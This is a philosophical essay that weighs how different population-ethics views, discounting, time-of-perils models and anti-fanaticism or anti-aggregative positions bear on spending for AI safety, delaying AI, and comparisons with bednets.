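The best-known objection to negative utilitarianism comes from the philosopher R. N. Smart, who imagined a weapon that could kill every human instantly and painlessly. Since everyone would otherwise suffer at some point, a negative utilitarian seems obliged to approve of using it. But as Mogensen notes, the objection leaves out animals, who would go on suffering without us. Human extinction reduces suffering only if people would cause more of it in the future than they would prevent.

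David Benatar reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. He argues that coming into existence is always a harm, because avoiding pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy the benefit, while missing out on pleasure is bad only for someone who exists. However, he accepts that a life of mild pleasure with no pain would be no worse than never existing. Mogensen compares a life like this, with 1 unit of well-being in each of two periods, to a life with 5 in the first period and −1 in the second. The second life seems better, even though it contains some pain. If it is, it can't be worse than never existing, and Benatar's conclusion fails.

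There is some evidence that human lives are good. In one large international survey, about 84% of people said they were very happy or quite happy. People may exaggerate their happiness, but they also try hard to improve their lives, and technology gives them more ways to do it. Animals may also need us, because the Sun will gradually brighten and make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, and only a technological civilisation could protect other species from that.

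The treatment of farmed animals is the strongest evidence on the other side. In 2007, American farms produced nearly 9 billion chickens for meat, and many people think that these birds' lives are not worth living. Others disagree. The agricultural economists Norwood and Lusk point out that the birds have plenty of food and water and that only about 5% die before slaughter. Either way, people have treated animals like this on an enormous scale for the sake of slightly cheaper food. If digital minds can suffer, and people treat them as tools too, the number of victims could be far larger because digital minds would be easy to copy.

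The effect on wild animals is even harder to judge. Populations of land vertebrates fell by an average of 28% over about 40 years, largely because of human activity. If wild animals mostly have good lives, this is a serious loss. But many species produce vast numbers of young, nearly all of which die early, so most wild animals may suffer more than they flourish. In that case, a shrinking population might be an improvement. The decline could therefore count for or against human survival, depending on what life is like for the young that die early.

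*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* takes the optimistic side, but it argues that nearly all of the expected value or harm lies in futures where our descendants settle space. Surveys of happiness today are weak evidence about those futures, because most of their inhabitants may be digital, and nobody knows whether such minds would be treated well or could feel anything. Survival also allows for much worse outcomes than extinction does. If humans disappeared and no AI took their place, suffering on Earth would end when the planet became uninhabitable, whereas suffering could continue for much longer and on a far larger scale if humans spread to other stars.

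It seems reasonable to expect that future humans' lives will mostly be good. It is much harder to be confident about the lives of nonhuman beings, who could greatly outnumber humans.

A person who gives priority to reducing suffering may still have strong reasons to support AI safety. Research on preventing an AI from creating a workforce that suffers looks good on nearly every view discussed here, while research that only makes human survival more likely looks good on fewer of them.

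### Reasons that do not add up lives

Some people think extinction would be terrible but do not care how many people live in the future. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, defends the view that humanity is valuable in itself and that wanting it to survive is the right response to that value. He contrasts this with the view that humanity should continue because we should maximise the number of happy lives, other things being equal. In the same way, people who love a forest can want it to survive without wanting it to contain as many trees as possible.

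Mogensen connects Frick's argument to a kind of conservatism described by the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Conservatives in this sense want to keep valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something better. This view could supply the premise that Matthew Barnett found missing from the usual case for delaying AI, because someone who values humanity in this way can oppose its replacement by AI even if the AI civilisation would contain more well-being.

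One difficulty is that, as *‘Humanity’* points out, Frick leaves open what would count as humanity surviving. If it means the survival of our species, people who gradually turned themselves into something else would have destroyed what was valuable. If it means the survival of certain capacities, such as reasoning and moral judgment, AI successors might preserve what was valuable.

Mogensen also doubts that humanity deserves this kind of loyalty. Cohen wanted to conserve things that are good on the whole, not unjust institutions with some good features. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that after the Holocaust, humanity's end would no longer be a special tragedy. And a conservative who values existing species must consider that humans are driving many of them extinct. These are serious objections to treating humanity's value as obvious, but less persuasive reasons to be indifferent to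 its end, since a species capable of terrible things can also recognise them and try to stop.

Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) gives a reason to think it would be a loss, based on the lives of people who already exist. Scheffler asks us to imagine living out our normal lives knowing that an asteroid will destroy Earth 30 days after we die. Many people would find their lives much emptier. There would be little point in starting a long search for a cancer cure, and even writing a novel or maintaining a tradition might seem hollow. Much of what we now value depends on the assumption that others will come after us.

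In the ten-person example, suppose knowing they were the last would lower each person's well-being from 10 to 7. Ending would then score 70 on the present-people view, less than the 90 for Good. Someone could therefore want future people to exist without thinking it is good for those people to be born. But the argument works best when people see extinction coming. If an AI killed everyone without warning, nobody would have time to find life empty, although some people think a person's life can go worse if their projects fail after they die.

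Ord's argument about the past avoids this problem. If earlier generations built institutions and knowledge on the understanding that others would carry them forward, letting everything end could betray those generations even if the end came without warning. But it is hard to say how much we owe the dead. Most people feel some duty to keep promises to them, but few would accept great hardship to carry out all their wishes. Earlier generations also had many aims that we rightly ignore.

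Another reason to want humanity to continue is that people may achieve greater things in the future. Parfit thought that the highest achievements in art and science might lie centuries ahead. Mogensen replies that achievements may not simply add up. Francis Ford Coppola's career might have been more impressive if he had stopped after *Apocalypse Now*, because his later films lowered the overall standard. If human history works like that, a shorter one could be better. But that seems an odd reason to welcome extinction, since a long period of mediocre work would not make a society's best work any worse.

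In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong our species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. Impartial reasons may also favour survival for now, but Handfield expects them eventually to favour ending the species sooner. If this is right, reasons like Scheffler's can be strong for each generation without adding up to an enormous case for a future lasting billions of years.

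### What each view implies

To compare the views fairly, the facts have to stay the same. The table at the end of this section assumes that:

- AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the next decade, and a 10% chance over the century.
- Spending $10 billion on AI safety would remove a hundredth of the decade's risk, which saves 800,000 living people on average. Bednets would save 2.5 million for the same money.
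- Delaying advanced AI by ten years would lower the century's risk from 10% to 9%. If AI goes well, it gives everyone then alive another 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's 2026 model.
- If humanity survives, 100 trillion people will live in the future. Their lives will be good on balance, except where the table states otherwise.
- If AI kills everyone, it leaves no minds of its own that matter morally.

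On these assumptions, AI safety spending easily passes Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test, but it does less for living people than bednets would. The ten-year delay shortens each living person's life expectancy by about 260 years, a total loss equivalent to about 30 billion lives of 70 years each. On the total view, the delay is still justified, because cutting the risk by one percentage point saves a trillion future lives on average.

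What Frick's and Ord's reasons can justify depends on how much humanity's survival is worth apart from the lives of individuals. For AI safety to beat bednets, survival would have to be worth at least 17 billion lives, or about twice the number of people now alive. Many people might accept that. To justify the delay, survival would have to be worth about 3 trillion lives. Someone could believe this, but a general feeling that extinction would be especially tragic isn't enough to support a figure that high.

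Scheffler's argument can add less to the loss, because it concerns only what makes life worthwhile for people alive today. Even if extinction took away everything they had valued in their lives so far, as well as their remaining years, the loss would at most roughly double. The spending would then do as much good as saving 1.6 million people, which is still fewer than bednets would save.

Some of the answers depend on the facts. If AI takeover would leave a huge population of digital minds with worse lives than they could have had, a wide person-affecting view could support the priority conclusion too, and perhaps the delay conclusion. If the risk over the next decade were 10%, AI safety would rank above bednets even on the present-people view.

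| View | Modest conclusion | Priority conclusion | Delay conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view, good future | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total view, bad future | No | No | No |
| Average view | Yes, if future lives are clearly better than the average of all other lives | On the same condition | On the same condition |
| Critical-level view | Yes, if most future lives are well above the level | On the same condition | On the same condition |
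| Present-people view | Yes | No | No |
| Wide person-affecting view | Yes | No | No |
| Simple asymmetry | No, if more than about 1 future life in 12,500 is miserable | No | No |
| Asymmetry with greedy neutrality | Only if duties to living people count separately | No | No |
| Negative utilitarianism | Only if human survival would reduce total suffering | On the same condition | On the same condition |
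| Scheffler's reliance on successors | Yes | No | No |
| Frick's value of humanity, or Ord's duties to the past | Yes | Only if survival itself is worth more than 17 billion lives | Only if it is worth more than about 3 trillion lives |

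## How long the future lasts and how much it counts

On the total view, a ten-year delay was justified because each percentage point of extinction risk meant an expected loss of a trillion future lives. That figure relies on a forecast that humanity will last about a million years if AI does not kill everyone. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes the forecast while accepting the total view and expected value for the sake of argument. He argues that people who think existential risk is high should expect humanity's future to be short, and should therefore see less value in preventing a catastrophe now.

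### What a safer century is worth

His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value v, that every century carries the same risk of extinction r, and that nothing of value follows extinction. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

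At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged.

1. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r.
2. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself, plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which comes to v/r.
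3. The gain is fr × v/r, or f × v.

The value of reducing this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on r. When r is high, the project removes more danger, but the future it saves is shorter by the same proportion. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%, and eliminating it is worth one century, however long the future might have been.

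The result differs for a cut in risk measured in percentage points, because the value of that cut depends on the risk in later centuries. The table gives the value of one extra percentage point of survival now, assuming ten billion lives in each century.

| Risk in each later century | Expected length of the future, if we survive this century | Value of one extra point of survival | In lives |
|---|---|---|---|
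| 20% | 5 centuries | 0.05 centuries | 500 million |
| 1% | 100 centuries | 1 century | 10 billion |
| 0.1% | 1,000 centuries | 10 centuries | 100 billion |
| 0.01% | 10,000 centuries | 100 centuries | 1 trillion |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of 2,000, although both give every future person full weight. The earlier comparison's figure of a trillion lives requires later risk to be about 1 in 10,000 per century.

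Thorstad considers whether cutting only this century's risk could still be very valuable if the value of each century grows over time. His examples assume a 20% risk per century and a cut of one tenth. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, the cut is worth half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. If value stays constant, even a project that cut the risk by a tenth in every century would be worth only five-ninths as much as the present century.

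The time of perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the present period. It does work, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. Suppose again that the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period and that a project cuts this century's risk by a tenth. If the period lasts two centuries and later risk is 0.1%, the project is worth 16 centuries. (One sentence in the paper gives 160, but its formula and table both give 16.) If the period lasts ten centuries, the value falls to 2.8, and if it lasts fifty, to 0.1. If the period lasts two centuries but later risk is 1%, the value is 1.6.

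Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

### Large is not the same as astronomical

The model weakens the case for AI safety less than it may seem to. Even if later risk stays at 20% a century, the cut of 0.001 percentage points that Greaves and MacAskill expect from $1 billion would save 500,000 lives on average. That is $2,000 per life, half the cost of saving a life with bednets. Their estimate of a trillion lives per $100 no longer holds, but AI safety is still more cost-effective than bednets if they are right about how much the money reduces risk. Thorstad himself allows that some work on existential risk may be worth funding for the sake of people alive today.

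Nobody knows how high risk will be in later centuries, and this uncertainty favours the longtermist. Suppose there is a 99% chance that risk stays at 20% a century and a 1% chance that it falls to 0.01%. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is then worth 1.05 centuries on average, and about 95% of that value comes from the unlikely case. Thorstad conceded in an online discussion that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the time of perils restores astronomical value on many assumptions. He replied that critics usually look for one objection that defeats longtermism on its own, whereas he prefers "shedding zeroes", or using several objections that each remove part of the value. That strategy is reasonable, but it has to reduce the value by many orders of magnitude. Someone who ranks acts strictly by expected value can resist it by continuing to assign a small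 probability to a very long and safe future.

### Three corrections

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this approach to published estimates.

The first mistake Thorstad identifies is confusing the risk in one period with the risk over the whole future. Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives assumes that humanity could last a billion years. But if the risk is the same in every century, even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long requires a risk below about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad says 1.6). That is roughly 100,000 times lower than many longtermists' estimates of the current risk. Lasting that long would also require extraordinary cooperation between generations. If the present generation runs a one-in-ten risk and the target is an average of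 one in a million, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down to the target.

The second mistake is to ignore other dangers. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 what society would get for spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years. Thorstad recalculates their estimate with a constant background risk of extinction, and then also assumes that the money reduces biological risk only in this century. These are his results for one of their three models.

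| Assumption | Cost per year of life, 1% total risk a century | Cost per year of life, 20% total risk a century |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, with no background risk | $18 to $50 | $18 to $50 |
| With background risk | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| With background risk, and a benefit in this century only | $1,800 to $5,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

At a 20% risk, the two corrections together raise the cost about 2,000-fold. The project might still pass a cost-benefit test, since many governments would pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life. But it is no longer as cost-effective as global health programmes, which Thorstad puts at about $100 per year of life.

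Both corrections assume that risk stays constant. If the dangerous period is about to end, as the time of perils hypothesis holds, cutting this century's risk also cuts the total risk, and Bostrom's arithmetic is roughly right. Thorstad mostly sets that hypothesis aside in this paper, so the two corrections show how much depends on it but are not additional evidence against it.

The third mistake is to treat the number of people a planet could support as a forecast of how many will live there. Fertility has fallen below replacement in most rich countries. Demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even with no extinction risk. MacAskill had illustrated the size of the future with 50 million billion lives, about two million times as many. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI,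 spending on safety does as much good as spending on bednets if there are 25 billion future lives, so the two are about equal under this projection.

One objection is that groups with large families will make up a growing share of the population. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that children do not reliably have as many children as their parents did. But he accepts that such long-range projections are uncertain. It would be surprising if the fertility rate stayed the same for thousands of years. As with later risk, if there is even a modest chance that the population recovers, the futures in which it does would account for most of the average.

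Thorstad also tests a much more hopeful model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which humanity starts settling the stars within a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. In one of Tarsney's comparisons, reducing extinction risk beats spending on global health as long as later risk is below about 1.3% a century. If settlers instead spend a thousand years filling each new planet before moving on, as Thorstad supposes, later risk has to be below about 0.15% a century. He adds that digital minds programmed to expand might fill space much faster than people, which makes the case for a vast future depend even more on whether such minds count.

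### Why later risk might fall

Longtermists give several reasons for expecting a time of perils. One, suggested by Sagan and Ord, is that humanity will become wiser. *High risk, low reward* objects that neither explains why wisdom should grow quickly or how far it would reduce the danger. Greater unity, for example, would lead governments to consider everyone's safety instead of only their own citizens'. But a country with 5% of the world's people would then be considering at most 20 times as many people, whereas risk has to fall from Ord's one in six to about one in 10,000. Growing wisdom therefore seems a weak reason to expect a time of perils.

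Settling space has a clearer mechanism for reducing risk, since an asteroid that destroyed Earth would leave other planets untouched. However, Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only 1 in 10,000. The main dangers he lists are AI and engineered pandemics, and a superintelligent machine or a deliberately released pathogen could probably reach Mars. Colonies around distant stars might be safe from each other, but Thorstad expects these to take many millennia to establish. At a 20% risk per century, humanity would have an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries and about a 1 in 70,000 chance of lasting fifty. Space settlement could therefore keep risk low once something else had reduced it.

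Thorstad leaves out the reply that matters most here, which concerns AI, because he says in a note that AI raises too many conceptual and empirical questions for one paper. His model assumes that the danger recurs every century, but the danger from AI may not. If people build superintelligence and survive, the worst of that danger may be over.

Even so, getting past AI would not make the future very long unless AI also suppressed the other dangers. Ord's estimates of one in six for total risk and one in ten for AI leave a risk of about 7% from everything else. If the AI risk vanished after this century and the other risks stayed the same, raising the chance of surviving this century by one percentage point would add 0.14 centuries to the expected length of the future, up from 0.06.

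In a 2022 comment reproduced in the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, Carl Shulman says that existential risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. This is partly because he expects wealth and technology to protect people from natural disasters, aligned AI to block threats from misaligned AI, and advanced technology to make policies stable. For example, AI police might enforce a ban on war with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

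Shulman's argument is only an outline. It describes how risk could fall without estimating how likely that is, or explaining why risk would fall almost to zero instead of settling at 1% a century. It also reintroduces a value judgment, because a police system that nobody could ever remove might prevent extinction but also be a permanent dictatorship, the outcome other longtermists fear most. And if only aligned AI can end the time of perils, a permanent ban on AI would avoid the danger from AI but leave the other dangers in place. On the total view, Shulman's reasoning supports a careful delay much better than a permanent ban.

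### Growth that pays for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, offer the most detailed argument for a time of perils. They note that its supporters have mostly asserted it without a strong defence. In their model, technology makes society both richer and more dangerous, and people can give up some consumption to reduce the danger, through regulation or spending on safety. The yearly risk of catastrophe is

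risk = constant × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep. The exponent α measures how quickly technology adds to the risk, and β how strongly the risk responds to sacrifice.

While people are poor, they value extra consumption more than extra safety, so they give up no income for safety and the risk rises. As they grow richer, another dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so they give up a growing share of their income for safety and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve economists use for pollution.

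Humanity can survive indefinitely in the model only if two conditions hold. Safety measures must be effective enough that better technology lets a society lower its risk without consuming less (β must exceed α), and each doubling of consumption must add less well-being than the one before. In an illustrative simulation where both conditions hold, today's risk is 0.1% a year and the planner discounts the future at 2% a year. The risk peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making. People in the model protect the distant future mainly because they are rich and want to go on living, so a long future need not depend on anyone being a longtermist.

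Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model, by Aschenbrenner alone, partly because it treated consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people who worry about AI and bioweapons blame technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the newer model answers this objection. His other objections still have force. Safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a system that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them towards it. Safety is also a global public good, so each country would rather let others pay for it. The model assumes that governments choose the best policy, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge Shulman and Thornley's argument that actual policy falls far short.

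*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds a difficulty specific to AI. If powerful systems have fixed values before anyone realises that growth is raising the risk, society may never take the precautions the model predicts. The evidence from other dangers is more encouraging. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that health has taken a rapidly growing share of spending and research on alternative energy has risen sharply. But people have had many chances to learn from disease and pollution, and may get only one with superintelligent AI.

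Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore argue for the time of perils instead of assuming it, but their argument is awkward for advocates of delay. If the risk comes from living with dangerous technology, faster growth shortens the dangerous period. In their simulation, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and may be high. It finds no such general rule when the danger comes from developing a new technology rather than from having it, which may be the better description of AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also allow for slowing one dangerous technology while the rest of the economy grows.

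### Caring less about later lives

Pure time discounting can reduce the weight of the future even if humanity is certain to survive. At 1% a year, a benefit 500 years away keeps about 0.7% of its weight. A world with ten billion new lives every century, continuing forever, would count for about as much as ten billion lives today. Everything after the first thousand years would add almost nothing to that total. The size of the long future and the dispute about later risk would then hardly matter.

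But discounting at this rate would not make AI safety a poor cause. The ten billion discounted future lives and the 8 billion people alive now add up to 18 billion. That is almost three-quarters of the 25 billion lives at which, on Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending on AI safety does as much good as spending on bednets. If the risk over the century were 1% instead of their 0.1%, and any catastrophe came soon, spending on AI safety would do about seven times as much good as spending on bednets.

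The economist Frank Ramsey objected to pure time discounting in 1928, and Parfit was among the philosophers who later argued against it. The basic objection is that how much someone's suffering matters does not seem to depend on when it happens. Suppose a company must choose between two sites for toxic waste. One will leak now and kill one person, and the other will leak in 500 years and kill 100. A discount rate of 1% a year implies that the company should choose the second site, even though the people it kills would be no less real and would suffer no less. By the same reasoning, someone in 1526 could have treated each of our lives as worth less than a hundredth of their own.

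The most promising defence of pure time discounting appeals to special concern for people close to us. Mogensen discusses it in a 2022 paper, *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, where δ is the discount rate. Most people think it is acceptable for parents to care more about their own children than about strangers. We may also have closer ties to our grandchildren's generation than to people born in 2500. If so, giving later people less weight could be a form of loyalty rather than a prejudice against people born later.

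Loyalty to people we have close ties with could justify some discounting of future lives, but probably not at a constant rate forever. Someone born in 3500 is hardly more of a stranger to us than someone born in 2500, so the weight we give future lives should level off. If it levelled off at a thousandth of the weight of a present life, 100 trillion future lives would still count as much as 100 billion lives today. Many people alive now are also strangers to us. A donor in a rich country has no close ties to most of the children whom bednets protect, so loyalty does not clearly favour those children over future people. Loyalty also bears on whom we may favour, which is a different question from which outcome is better.

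Some reasons for discounting have nothing to do with the worth of later lives. If future people are richer, an extra dollar will do less for them, so money they receive should count for less. Their wealth is no reason to give less weight to their survival. If anything, it is a reason to give their survival more weight, because richer people have better lives.

Another reason to discount later benefits is that future people may never exist. A 20% risk of extinction each century reduces the expected value of later benefits about as much as a discount rate of 0.22% a year. *High risk, low reward* suggests that some opponents of longtermism could therefore rely on uncertainty and give up pure time discounting. They would avoid a value judgment that many philosophers reject, but their discount would be much weaker. At a 20% risk per century, a benefit 500 years away keeps about a third of its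 weight. The risk would have to be about 63% a century to match a 1% annual discount rate.

The two kinds of discounting also respond differently to evidence. If we learned that extinction risk would soon fall to almost nothing, anyone who discounted only for uncertainty would have to give the distant future nearly full weight, but someone who discounted for time alone could go on ignoring it.

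## How to decide when the values are disputed

The disputes over population, later risk and discounting all concern the inputs to an expected-value calculation. Philosophers also dispute premise 6, which ranks acts by their expected value, because following it leads to strange choices when one option offers a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

### Tiny chances of enormous goods

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works 99.9% of the time. The next ticket gives 100 years and works about 99.8% of the time. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance of success by only 0.1%, so each one looks worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for a number of years with 50,000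 zeros, but it has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unwelcome features:

- **Recklessness:** However good a sure thing is, and however small a chance is, some finite prize is large enough to make the chance better than the sure thing.
- **Timidity:** Sometimes no increase in a prize, however vast, can make up for a tiny fall in the chance of getting it.
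- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Many philosophers call recklessness "fanaticism". The total view combined with expected value is fanatical, because the total view puts no limit on how much good an outcome can contain.

A timid theory avoids this but has a problem of its own. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A new version keeps the 10% chance of winning, but a win saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. That is clearly an improvement. Another version saves 100,000 or 998 with the same odds, which is better again. After 1,000 such steps, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. Some timid theories have to deny that this final raffle is better than the original, even though every step was an obvious improvement.

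The most natural timid theory puts a ceiling on value, so that extra good counts for less and less as the world approaches it. The value of an act then depends on how much good the world already contains. If enough wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would have only trivial value.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that we should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. In its test case, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter. A fanatic funds the research because it has a minute chance, perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, of making infinitely many blissful lives possible.

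Wilkinson accepts that this seems absurd but says we should not trust our intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These mistakes are a good reason to distrust anyone who dismisses a 1% risk from AI, but a much weaker reason to distrust intuitions about a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, which nobody has experience of judging.

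Wilkinson's stronger argument concerns ancient Egypt. Nothing we do can change how well life went there, so it shouldn't affect our choices. Someone who rejects fanaticism prefers a modest sure good to a tiny chance of a huge one. But the total value under either option also includes the same uncertain amount of past value. If that uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, the risky option gives at least as high a chance of reaching every possible level of total value, and a higher chance of reaching some, so it must be the better option. Whether this person should take the gamble therefore depends on how unsure they are about the Egyptians' happiness. The forum post *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism* points out that Greaves and MacAskill cite Wilkinson's paper in one of their replies to the worry about tiny probabilities.

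However, fanaticism also has bizarre results, so neither side can claim that its view is simply common sense. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on very weak assumptions, a reckless theory must rank any chance of an infinite good above any finite good. Our descendants might be almost certain that infinite value is impossible, and have to choose between building an extremely good finite utopia and spending nearly everything on looking for a way to achieve infinite value. Under a reckless theory, they should probably keep looking, even as each failure makes success less likely.

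### Whether AI risk is such a case

The chance of an AI catastrophe is different from the chance that a particular contribution averts it. This distinction matters because people sometimes dismiss AI safety as a bet on a tiny probability.

| Event | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe this century (Ord) | 1 in 10 |
| A $400 billion programme prevents a global catastrophe this decade (Shulman and Thornley) | 1 in 1,000 |
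| $1 billion of AI safety spending prevents an AI catastrophe (Greaves and MacAskill) | 1 in 100,000 |
| A $100 donation prevents one | 1 in a trillion |

The first figure is far higher than the tiny probability on the devil's last ticket. If Ord's estimate is even roughly right, or the researchers' median answer of 5% or 10% is, the risk from AI is of a familiar size, like the risk of heart surgery. People also act on risks as small as the middle figures. An American's chance of dying in a car accident is about 1 in 1,000 over ten years, or about 1 in 7 million per trip at two trips a day, and most people still fasten their seat belts. Only the last figure is far outside ordinary experience.

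Even the $100 donation differs from the positronium research. Suppose someone ignores every outcome with a chance below 1 in 1,000. They can ignore the infinite blissful lives, whose chance is tiny whatever they do, but not an AI catastrophe, whose chance is about 10% with or without the donation. The donation lowers that 10% very slightly, and under this rule they have no reason to disregard the change.

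One could instead ignore any act that changes the chances by less than some amount, but the answer would then depend on whether we look at one donor or at all of them. Ten million people who could each give $100 would all be right to do nothing, although together they could give $1 billion. The philosopher Petra Kosonen defends longtermism even assuming we should discount small probabilities, according to another forum post, *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*.

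Estimates of how many future lives are at stake depend heavily on tiny probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill's main figure of 10²⁴ lives depends on small chances that humanity settles the galaxy. Thorstad conceded that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils can restore astronomical value. Someone who ignores chances below 1 in 1,000 can ignore both possibilities. Rejecting fanaticism therefore makes Thorstad's objections much stronger, because longtermists can no longer answer them by pointing to an unlikely but enormous future.

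A ceiling on value has a similar effect, depending on where it lies. On the earlier assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI safety does more good than spending it on bednets if humanity's survival is worth at least 17 billion lives beyond those of people alive now. For a ten-year delay to be justified, survival must be worth about 3 trillion. If the value of the future could never exceed that of a trillion lives, AI safety could still be a better use of the money than bednets, but the case for the delay would fail.

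The modest conclusion avoids the problem because it doesn't rely on a vast payoff. It is based on the value of the lives of people alive today, and it requires a government to take a probability of about 1 in 65,000 seriously when $10 billion is at stake.

### Claims that may not add up

Another objection is that people don't always have to bring about the outcome with more total well-being, even if that outcome is better. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, gives the example of a driverless train heading for an unconscious man. A bystander can stop it, but every passenger will then be late. Letting the man die seems wrong however many passengers there are, even though with enough of them their combined inconvenience might be the greater total harm. One explanation is that we have to justify our choice to each person separately, and no passenger has a complaint anywhere near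 as strong as the man's.

Curran applies this to a philanthropist called Arthur. He can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients who would otherwise die, or he can fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of an AI disaster that would kill them all, and his money would halve that risk. The research would save 50 lives in expectation.

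Arthur can look at people's prospects before the outcome is known, which philosophers call the ex ante view. Each patient gains a near-certainty of survival, while each citizen's chance of survival improves by five in ten million. If only the strongest individual claim counts, Arthur should clearly favor the patients.

Some philosophers allow weaker claims to add up if they are close enough in strength to the strongest one. For example, ten people facing paralysis might outweigh one facing death. Curran tests closeness by asking what someone may refuse to do for another person. A man who sees a child choking on the other side of a road ought to cross to help, even at a tiny risk of being hit by a car. A tiny risk of death is therefore too weak a claim to compete with a near-certain death, however many people face the tiny risk.

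Arthur can also take the ex post view, which considers the harms that people would actually suffer. On this view, the case for the research is weaker than comparing 50 expected deaths with ten suggests, because the disaster would kill either 100 million people or nobody. If Arthur treats the patients, he can be almost certain that nobody will die as a result. If he chose the research instead, he would find it hard to tell the patients that he let them die to save 50 others. He would have a much better justification if each citizen ran an independent risk, because he could then expect about 50 actual deaths.

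Curran argues that the strength of someone's claim to help depends on how much the help would reduce their risk. Curran's example starts from a very low risk, and many people think the risk from AI is high, but on this view that difference doesn't matter. Someone facing a 10% risk would have only a weak claim to help that lowers it by one in a million. Curran allows some exceptions, such as money left in a trust that will very probably benefit future people. People whose prospects are already terrible might also have stronger claims.

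Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, finds the conflict even where there is no risk. In the paper's example, a donor can either pay for one life-saving treatment now or set up a foundation that will treat a million minor ailments over several centuries. Longtermist reasoning favours the foundation, but anyone who refuses to add up small claims must save the life.

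Heikkinen traces the conflict to the idea that high enough stakes override ordinary moral limits. That idea is convincing when someone lies to save ten lives, because each of the ten has a stronger claim than the person who hears the lie. It is much less convincing when we let someone die so that nobody in the history of the universe breaks a fingernail. Stakes can be high because of strong claims or because of a huge number of weak ones, and only strong claims clearly justify overriding a limit.

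These objections weaken the case for AI safety less than Arthur's choice suggests, at least on the ex ante view. Few large programmes resemble his ten patients. Suppose a bednet costs $5 and protects one child. At $4,000 per life saved, each net lowers a child's risk of death by about 1 in 800. On the earlier assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI safety would lower everyone's risk of death by about 1 in 10,000. Someone could reasonably refuse to run a 1 in 10,000 risk to spare a stranger a 1 in 800 risk, so the two kinds of claim seem close enough in strength to be added together. Bednets still come out ahead, but because they save more living people (2.5 million, against 800,000) and not because the claims of those helped by AI safety are too weak to count.

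The result changes with the size of the budget. A $100 donation would buy 20 nets, each of which would still lower a child's risk by 1 in 800, but the same donation to AI safety would lower everyone's risk by one in a trillion. So the ex ante view might let a government fund AI safety while forbidding each citizen to donate to it. It is hard to see why the amount should matter so much. On the ex post view, bednets have the stronger case at any scale, because a large programme will almost certainly save children, while the AI spending will probably save nobody.

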